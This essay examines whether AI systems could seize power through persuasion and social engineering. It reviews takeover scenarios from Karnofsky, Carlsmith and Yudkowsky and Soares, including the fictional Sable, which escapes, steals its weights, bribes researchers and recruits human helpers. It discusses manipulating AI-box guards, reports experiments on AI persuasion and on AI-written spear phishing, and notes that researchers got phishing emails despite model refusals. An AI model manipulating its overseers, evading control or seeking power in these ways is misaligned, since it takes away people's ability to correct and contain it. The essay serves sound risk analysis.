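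In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tries to do without this step. He assumes AIs only about as capable as people and relies on their numbers instead. In his example, training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The computing power used for training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

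In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies through deception, manipulation and threats, but also through honest promises. They might tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. The allies rent servers and buy property where the AIs can operate safe from shutdown. Because a human is the legal owner, the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong.

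This version needs far less persuasive skill than the AI-box games, since an AI with 300 million copies could still succeed after a great many refusals. Its weak point is that the number of copies determines how many people the AIs could talk to, but not how many would agree to help or how many would call the police.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) briefly describes a robot that seeks power through an open bargain with one person. The robot convinces the person to carry out its detailed instructions, and promises to put them in charge of Earth once it rules the universe. The person could accept knowing exactly what the robot is, so teaching people to spot fakes would not protect against such an offer.

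*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is more cautious about human help. Its first premise, as restated in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), counts persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that give significant power to anyone who is very good at them. Carlsmith says that an AI might obtain human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion, and might also seek wider social influence, for instance by lobbying or supporting particular politicians. But he stresses that seeking power is a long way from getting it. An AI that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AIs of its own.

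Carlsmith also points out that an AI would need less human labour in a more automated economy. Automated factories and laboratories would be easier for it to control than ones that need workers. As automation spreads, people therefore control less of what an AI needs, and the first premise becomes less true. This would reduce an AI's need for social engineering, but it would not make people safer.

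### Alice and Sable

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of his institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI.

The page about boxing on the book's website mainly argues that nobody builds a sufficiently smart AI in order to leave it alone. Suppose the AI may talk only to a woman called Alice, and its owners hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice will have to act for the AI, doing many things that she doesn't fully understand, since otherwise people could have invented the technology themselves. The book's authors also think that such an AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid guard, but they say readers often mistake this for their main point.

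Alice never breaks a rule, and the AI may never need to persuade her of anything unusual, because following its instructions is her job. This makes the argument more robust than the one about the guard. The danger now comes from her employers' decision to use results they can't check, rather than from any weakness in Alice. They could use only results they can check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line, but they would then have to give up much of what they wanted the AI for, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

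The page also calls boxing quaint, because AI companies now connect their models to the internet, email and nearly everything else. It concedes that companies don't give models online access during training, but points out that the training computers are connected to the internet.

The longest illustration in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes how Sable uses people after it escapes from its maker. Its copies befriend isolated people, defraud vulnerable ones, and run social media personas through human stand-ins. They also earn wages as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video in job interviews. A human intermediary houses robots for Sable in a remote barn. To get into biology laboratories, Sable bribes researchers, funds questionable foreign labs, and promotes laboratory software with built-in AI.

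In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable combines every approach in the earlier texts, including friendship, fraud, bribes and ordinary paid work. Yet it can't reach some military AI labs because their networks have no connection to the outside. Those labs presumably have employees who go home and use their phones, and if persuasion were always enough, Sable could have worked through those employees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details are only illustrations, so this isn't a concession that persuasion has limits. But the story can't be evidence that the steps would work either, because they decided which characters would cooperate.

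Sable also hacks. The story suggests several ways it may have stolen its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), including by exploiting software flaws. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, quotes a passage from the book in which copies of Sable break into their maker's systems and replace the weights of the maker's next model.

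The other authors also expect an AI to hack computers. Bostrom lists hacking next to social manipulation, and Carlsmith says that many routes to power would go more smoothly for an AI that could hack easily. In Karnofsky's scenario with only a few AIs, the AI first breaks into servers to copy itself, then recruits people. These authors therefore make a weaker claim, that an AI would have several routes and blocking one might not stop it, not that it could do without hacking. Only the AI-box games test persuasion on its own, and they end when the AI is released.

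### Several guards who distrust one another

Yudkowsky's rules exclude the obvious precaution of having more than one guard. He listed committees among the variants others might test, but said he had no time to run them himself.

How much a committee helps depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of three guards gives in with the same probability, independently of the others. The upper row of the table uses Yudkowsky's success rate of three in five, and the lower row uses an invented rate of one in five.

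| Chance that each guard gives in | All three must agree | Two of the three must agree | Any one can open the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 65% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 10% | 49% |

Requiring every guard to agree makes escape much less likely. Requiring a majority makes it slightly more likely if the guards are as easy to persuade as Yudkowsky's were. If each guard has a key that works alone, adding guards makes escape much more likely. Mitnick gave the Senate a similar explanation of why large organisations are easier to get into. One variant Yudkowsky suggested resembles the arrangement with separate keys, since every guard can free the AI but has no right to do so without the others.

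In that variant the AI can talk to each guard secretly, and the guards can report what it said. If any guard who refuses raises the alarm, and the alarm gets the AI shut down, the AI has only one attempt. Even with three separate keys, its chance of success then falls from 49 percent to 20 percent, the same as with a single guard. Guards who distrust one another are also more likely to check whether a colleague has had a private conversation with the AI.

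The best reply is that the guards' decisions wouldn't be independent. Carlsmith expects that an AI with bad intentions and long-term goals would behave well in every test, because passing tests gets it deployed. All three guards would see the same excellent results, honestly draw the same false conclusion, and have nothing to report. A guard who had been won over could also argue the AI's case to the other two, who would trust a colleague more than a machine.

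Pressure to release an AI might also come from people other than its guards. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. During a pandemic, people would demand their help, and a politician who refused to use them would lose to one who did. A committee guarding a very useful AI would face similar demands from patients, investors and generals, and could be ordered to release it even if none of its members could be corrupted.

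Extra guards are a good defence against an AI that has to talk people into breaking a rule, if any guard can block its release and none can grant it alone. They help much less if the AI can get its release approved under the rules.

### Plans that need many people

A different objection to the large scenarios is that each additional helper could expose the plan. Anyone who has to deceive, pay or threaten thousands of people will eventually approach someone who does. Susan Headley testified against her accomplices, and an AI's helpers could do the same.

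Carlsmith notes that power-seeking becomes harder once people detect it, and that governments, banks and computing companies monitor activity on their premises. Some activities, such as manufacturing or developing new technology, may need so much infrastructure that they are hard to hide. He thinks it plausible that AIs will at some point steal money or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain the damage and then tighten laws and safety standards. An AI's early failures could therefore make its later attempts harder.

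One reply is that most helpers wouldn't know there was anything to expose. Mitnick's tax clerks thought they were doing a colleague a favour. Karnofsky says that a group of people renting servers for an AI might look like a financial trading firm. Copies of the AI could also do all the work that needs only a computer, so a plan that would take a thousand human conspirators might need far fewer people. Keeping helpers ignorant would work well for renting servers and receiving parcels. It would work less well for skilled laboratory work, where people talk to one another and have to understand what they are making to do it properly.

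Another reply is that people would notice but might not act in time. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which there are some warning signs but people go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. Carlsmith uses the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions kept growing. He adds that a more capable AI can better predict which of its actions people would detect, so warnings might become rarer as the danger increases.

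These replies are reasonable, but the comparisons don't fit very well. Nobody can end climate change by switching off a server, and the people who profit from emissions have strong reasons to resist action. A company that catches its AI bribing a biologist can suspend the model the same afternoon. The company might not be able to if copies were already running on servers it doesn't control. Exposure is therefore a much greater threat to an AI early in its plan, when it has few helpers and its developer can still turn it off.

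Some scenarios avoid the objection because the AI doesn't hide. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that AIs seeking power might at some point operate in the open, with support or tolerance from some humans. Karnofsky imagines a known AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack small countries today. Such an AI has no secret for a helper to betray, but it has to find supporters who know what they are supporting, and the phone hackers offer almost no precedent for that.

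## How persuasive AI models are, and how manipulation is tested

The argument that an AI could get large favours just by talking depends on persuasive skill continuing to grow with general capability. Sceptics think it levels off fairly early, because listeners decide for themselves what to believe and can always refuse. The debate used to be about propaganda and election campaigns, but more recently researchers have had AI models argue with tens of thousands of people and measured how much those people changed their minds.

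### The case for a ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people can't be very gullible by nature, because listeners who believed everything would have lost out to liars. He says people compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider the speaker's competence and possible reasons for misleading them. They usually reject claims that do badly on these checks. Mercier thinks propaganda and advertising succeed mainly when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe.

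Election research supports him. In a 2018 review, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns' canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate was that these efforts had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns could sometimes change minds long before the vote, but the effect faded.

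These limits apply best to open attempts to change someone's mind, like those in Yudkowsky's AI-box games, and less well to impersonation. The tax employees whom Kevin Mitnick phoned thought a colleague was asking for ordinary help. They didn't change their minds about anything, and the checks that Mercier describes wrongly led them to trust him. Most of the phone hackers' methods would still work even if there were a firm limit on persuasion.

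Supporters of the argument can also reply that campaigns rarely put much effort into persuading any one voter. A leaflet takes seconds to read, and a long conversation with every voter would cost too much. Canvassers who do take the time can get better results. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. An AI can hold a conversation that long with almost anyone at very little cost. If campaigns failed because personal attention was expensive, AI conversations should be more persuasive than leaflets.

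### Political conversations with AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, tested how persuasive 19 AI models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model that had been told which position to argue for, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

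On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the assigned position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41 percent further by chatting than with a single 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 52 percent further. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. These results support the reply about personal attention, at least for people who agreed to take a paid survey. But the participants gave ratings rather than votes, and people may hold their views on a single policy less firmly than their loyalty to a party.

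Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 extra points. Post-training, when a company shapes how a model behaves, could make more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues predicted only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. This weakens the premise that persuasion grows with general capability, and it means someone could make a model more persuasive without making it more intelligent.

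The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the model that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal data made models only slightly more persuasive. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Other researchers have found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile are significantly more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and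 colleagues (2026) suggest that these findings conflict partly because studies define personalisation differently.

Neither result is a good guide to fraud, because personal information serves a different purpose there. Knowing someone's age in an argument about housing policy only helps with choosing between arguments, while a stranger who mentions the target's manager by name seems to belong to the company.

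The most effective instruction was to provide many facts and a lot of evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from research on human persuaders, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 extra points.

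Many of these claims were wrong. A fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the accuracy of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to rely on facts. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

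### AI against paid human persuaders

Studies comparing AI and human persuaders have often had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which AI did as well as people or better, and others in which it did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. Many studies also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard, which weakens the comparison.

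In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money for steering them to a particular answer. On about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

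People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of answers right, compared with 62 percent when a paid human argued for the wrong answer and 55 percent when Claude did. Claude therefore reduced accuracy about twice as much as the humans did, although most answers were still correct. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders, but it was better at misleading people.

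The quiz takers also became more vigilant, as Mercier would expect. They initially followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than a human, but this gap shrank by about 1 point with each question. After confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, they followed Claude 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent, but they showed no such change towards human persuaders. An AI that deals with the same person repeatedly may therefore lose some of its advantage if that person can check what it says, though a caller who makes a single request to a help desk doesn't face this problem.

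Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared several recent models with five groups of people in typed conversations about British policy, typically lasting about 14 minutes. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues for the experiment. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

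| Persuader | Preparation | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 points |
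| AI models | An instruction to provide information | About 13 points |

No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A phone call imposes a similar limit because people can only listen at the speed of speech. An AI could make far more calls than a person, but on each call it might be about as persuasive as an excellent human. This estimate of its persuasiveness is a guess, because the experiments used only text.

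These results also suggest how persuasion might reach a limit. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling them again, to about 114, would add only about as much as the first tripling did. At the same density, that would take nearly 6,000 words, more than most people can read in 14 minutes. A more intelligent model might find better arguments instead of more of them, but the experiments give little sign of this so far. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already moved people 11.8 points in the earlier study, though the comparison is rough because the issues and instructions differed. Companies have also released stronger models since.

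People were also worse at checking what they heard than Mercier's account suggests. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in earlier research, labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading hardly matters to someone who wants a password, because the employee only has to be convinced for a minute. But an AI that needs a scientist to keep working for a year would probably have to keep persuading the scientist.

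### From opinions to actions

Social engineering depends on getting someone to act, and changing their opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, and most of the chats were about one of eight real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

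The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. Effects on more demanding actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. The increase in clicks depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty.

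Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on whether they signed. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. A combination of strategies, including emotional appeals and small steps towards commitment, worked best for getting signatures. Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore overlook a more dangerous model that is better at getting people to act.

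Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but hadn't got round to signing. This suggests that an AI that needs helpers may find it easier to look for people who already agree than to convert opponents, at least for small tasks.

In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children also competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to get donations for the same charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may not be how they usually raise money. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

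Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied different kinds of action. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either discussed a subject (public policy, investments or food supplements) with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers invented the investment funds, the supplements and the charities, but the participants didn't know this when they decided what to do with their bonuses.

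The results varied by subject. People who talked to the model about investments were more likely than people who read cards to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. Those who discussed policy with it were more willing to sign a petition, but there was no clear effect on donations. In the health experiments, the model had no clear effect on whether people would pay for a trial of the supplement or consult an adviser. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries on almost every measure. A company that tests its model only on British political opinions could therefore misjudge how much the model influences Indian investors.

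### Costly, secret and forbidden requests

In all these experiments, participants could lose at most a few pounds or some time, and they had permission to do everything the model asked. Nobody had to hide what they were doing or risk a job. Phishing trials are closer to real social engineering because the targets often don't know about the test, but they mostly measure whether people click a link.

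Researchers can't easily close this gap. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so they use small losses to stand in for larger ones. An experimenter can't have an AI talk a hospital worker into releasing a pathogen. The mobile carriers' representatives who skipped identity checks broke rules, but they thought they were helping a customer.

How well the measured effects carry over to more serious requests depends on how many people were already close to agreeing. Suppose willingness to agree follows a bell curve, and a conversation raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation. If 50 percent of people would have signed a petition anyway, 69 percent would sign after the conversation, an increase close to the one in the petition experiments. If one person in a thousand would have broken a laboratory's safety rules anyway, about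 five in a thousand would do so after the conversation.

The same conversation thus barely changes the chance that any particular laboratory worker will break the rules, yet it produces nearly five times as many rule-breakers. An AI that can approach a million people would find almost 5,000 willing helpers instead of 1,000. About 995,000 people would refuse, and a few of them would probably report the approach.

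This calculation assumes that a conversation shifts people equally for both requests, which may not be true. Someone who breaks a serious rule can expect punishment, and many people would refuse on principle whatever the arguments. On the other hand, a real AI could use many methods that a survey chat can't, including money, threats or months of friendship.

Secrecy adds a further difficulty. Experiments usually measure what people do minutes after a conversation, before they have talked to anyone else. A person who has agreed to a secret plan goes home, thinks about it and may want to ask a friend for advice. The AI could try to stop the person from asking, but it would then have to influence much more of that person's life.

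### How companies test and limit manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how it works, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A model's attempt to manipulate someone can therefore fail and still count as manipulation, and not every change of mind a model causes is the result of manipulation. Google DeepMind's tests measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how much those people change.

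In one version of the tests, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use specific manipulative techniques, such as false urgency, social pressure and appeals to guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive the participant or make up information. Another AI model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't.

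More manipulation usually didn't change more minds. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in opinion, and attacks on an opposing group with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. The results still suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to judge how much influence a model has.

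In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities for which its safety framework sets thresholds. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company has to make a documented case that its safeguards are adequate. In version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", if the change is likely to result in additional severe harm.

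Google calls this threshold exploratory. It includes no number, so a 13-point change in political opinion wouldn't automatically meet or miss it. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches it, arguing that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, generally welcomes the update but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

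The threshold also covers only misuse, in which people use the model to manipulate others. It doesn't directly cover the AI in the strong claim, which manipulates people for its own ends. The framework deals with that danger through a separate level for models that could understand their situation and get around basic oversight. A model could be good at hiding from its developer's monitoring without being especially persuasive, or the reverse, so testing one ability can't replace testing the other.

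OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its original framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, has only three, and persuasion isn't among them. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

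The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion even from the list of risks it was still researching. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the original framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. This makes some sense, since no single company can stop political manipulation. But only the developer can test a model before release, and rules about political campaigning don't help support staff recognise an impostor on the phone.

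OpenAI's framework may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. OpenAI also updated the Model Spec in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

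In April 2024, Anthropic published measurements that, according to Liu and colleagues, suggested each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. These results fit the idea that persuasion grows with capability better than the later British results do, but Anthropic measured the effect of written arguments, not conversations.

European law mainly addresses the harm that manipulation causes. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with other parts of the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The others are cyberattacks,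 loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The code's description of manipulation covers attempts to influence both large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so it could apply to an AI that tries to win over a single guard. Opinion surveys of the general public can't test an AI's ability to do that. By signing the code in 2025, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk it no longer tracked under its own framework.

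## Deceptive messages written for one person

Phishers used to have to choose between sending one message to thousands of people and spending half an hour writing to one person. Most people ignore a mass email, but a message that mentions their own work is harder to dismiss. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Barracuda Networks, an email security company, suggesting that these targeted messages, known as spear phishing, make up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but play a part in 66 percent of data breaches. If AI can write a separate message for every target at almost no cost, criminals no longer have to choose. Several teams have tested this by sending emails to people who didn't know which messages belonged to a test.

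### How the message gets written

An attacker begins by collecting public facts about the target. Czybik and colleagues built a system that started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, and AI models running on the researchers' own hardware read the first five results and summarised what concerned the target in a short profile. A model then picked the most plausible sender from a list of invented ones, such as a conference organiser or a training provider, and wrote the email. Most of the emails were conference invitations, proposals to collaborate or administrative notices, because the targets worked at a university.

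The search can find nothing or the wrong person. About 48 percent of the university's 7,741 employees had no public information linked to their address. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, judged 88 percent of their tool's profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 percent described somebody else. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made the search easier than it would have been without those details.

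An attacker doesn't need many facts about a person to write them a deceptive message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh used an AI model to generate emails from 200 public Instagram profiles and found that 10 to 15 posts per profile supplied nearly all the useful information. A typical email used only one or two real details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented most of the other names in it. Phone hackers mixed true and false details in much the same way.

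The attacker then has to get the email delivered and answer convincingly if the target writes back with a question. The trials provide almost no evidence about replies, since each person received one email with a link. Heiding and colleagues' tool could learn from which emails got clicks, but it didn't hold conversations. An AI model could certainly write the answers, but it is unknown how many more people a longer exchange would deceive.

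### What has become cheap, and what hasn't

Two members of Heiding's team timed themselves doing the work by hand and needed about 23 minutes to research each target and another 10 to write the email. Their tool did both for about 4 cents in fees to AI companies. Czybik and colleagues reported that each email cost 3 cents and took 45 seconds of computing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier paper from Heiding's group, had already estimated a small difference in cost between an ordinary phishing attack (25 cents) and an automated personalised one (34 cents).

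The AI companies' safeguards did little to raise these costs. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for phishing emails, but the team got the emails anyway. They point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused more often would also refuse honest users. Czybik's team used models that anyone can download, so no company could monitor their work or close their account.

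The cost of delivery is harder to eliminate through automation. Mail systems filter by sender as well as text, and they block domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) that have sent too much suspicious mail, so spammers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this adds about a cent per email, which is already a fifth of the total cost.

Filters stop most phishing. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that filters at a large American university caught 18,693 attempts in 60 days and missed 934, or about 5 percent. But filters may do much worse against personalised emails from senders with no bad record. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through a university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They think the filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names, because the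 same invented people kept writing to different employees. The more emails an attacker sends from the same senders, the easier the campaign is for a filter to recognise, even if the wording varies.

Companies could also have an AI model screen incoming mail for phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15 percent of the AI-written emails that the team had sent to real people. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, since a model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate mail would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The university in Bethany's study delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so a false-alarm rate of even 1 percent would delay more than 3,000 legitimate messages a day.

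### A message from a friend

The best-known result on personalised phishing, a rise in the success rate from 16 to 72 percent, comes from an experiment that involved no AI. In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected lists of friends from social networking sites and emailed 487 students at Indiana University (*Social Phishing*, 2005). Each email appeared to come from one of the student's friends. Another 94 students got the same message from an invented person with a university address. The message linked to a website that clearly didn't belong to the university and asked for the student's university password.

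Among the students who thought a friend had written to them, 349 (72 percent) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16 percent) in the other group. The researchers did not store the passwords but checked them against the university's login system, which is a much stricter measure of success than counting clicks.

However, the result is weak evidence about personalised writing, because only the supposed sender differed between the groups. The students were all aged 18 to 24, and the researchers had picked people who revealed a lot about themselves online. The wording also seems to have mattered little. Because of a programming error, 260 students each received a message that was addressed to a friend and seemed to come from the student, and 139 of them still gave up their passwords.

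Attackers who can't convincingly pose as a friend lose much of this advantage. Heiding's team had to send its emails from its own domain, and recipients who found them suspicious most often mentioned the sender. The channel matters too. *Spear Phishing Attacks* (Schneier, 2017) describes an experiment by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth in which over 1,200 university students received a link to party pictures from someone who didn't exist. The click rate was 20 percent by email and 42.5 percent by Facebook message.

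### AI against human writers

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, supposedly for a study of targeted marketing, and sent them emails. Each type of email went to a group of about 25 people. Twelve percent clicked a link in an adapted spam email, compared with 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for emails Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each recipient, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked. The results first appeared in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and AI models have improved a great deal since.

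The trial shows that tailored emails got more clicks than spam, but it doesn't establish that AI matched the experts. With groups this small, the true click rate for the AI emails could be from about 35 to 71 percent. The experts also wrote one email aimed at researchers in general, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13.

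Bethany and colleagues studied a much larger sample, the 9,129 employees of a university that regularly ran phishing tests. A communications professional and OpenAI's GPT-4 each wrote emails from the same instructions. The researchers then edited the human versions slightly so that both had similar senders, subjects and urgency. All the emails seemed to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters, as they might if a criminal had taken over an employee's account.

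| Email | Clicked: human / AI | Entered data: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for professional development details | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| The university offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| An unknown colleague offers a job | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% / 12.2% | 4.8% / 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email, and chance could explain the overall gaps. The pretext mattered far more than the writer. An email from a supposed supervisor got data from about ten times as many people as a job offer from a stranger. Staff in IT and information security were no more careful than average, with 13 percent clicking and 5 percent entering data. The emails were standard texts with the recipient's name or similar details filled in, so the trial doesn't test whether AI is good at writing for one person.

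At the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, Czybik and colleagues tested deceptive emails that an AI had personalised using public information. They presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The emails got clicks from 10.0 percent of 3,310 employees. Generic emails got clicks from about 4 percent of recipients, whether a person or an AI had written them. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, using the same kind of public information and spending seven minutes on each. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 got a click.

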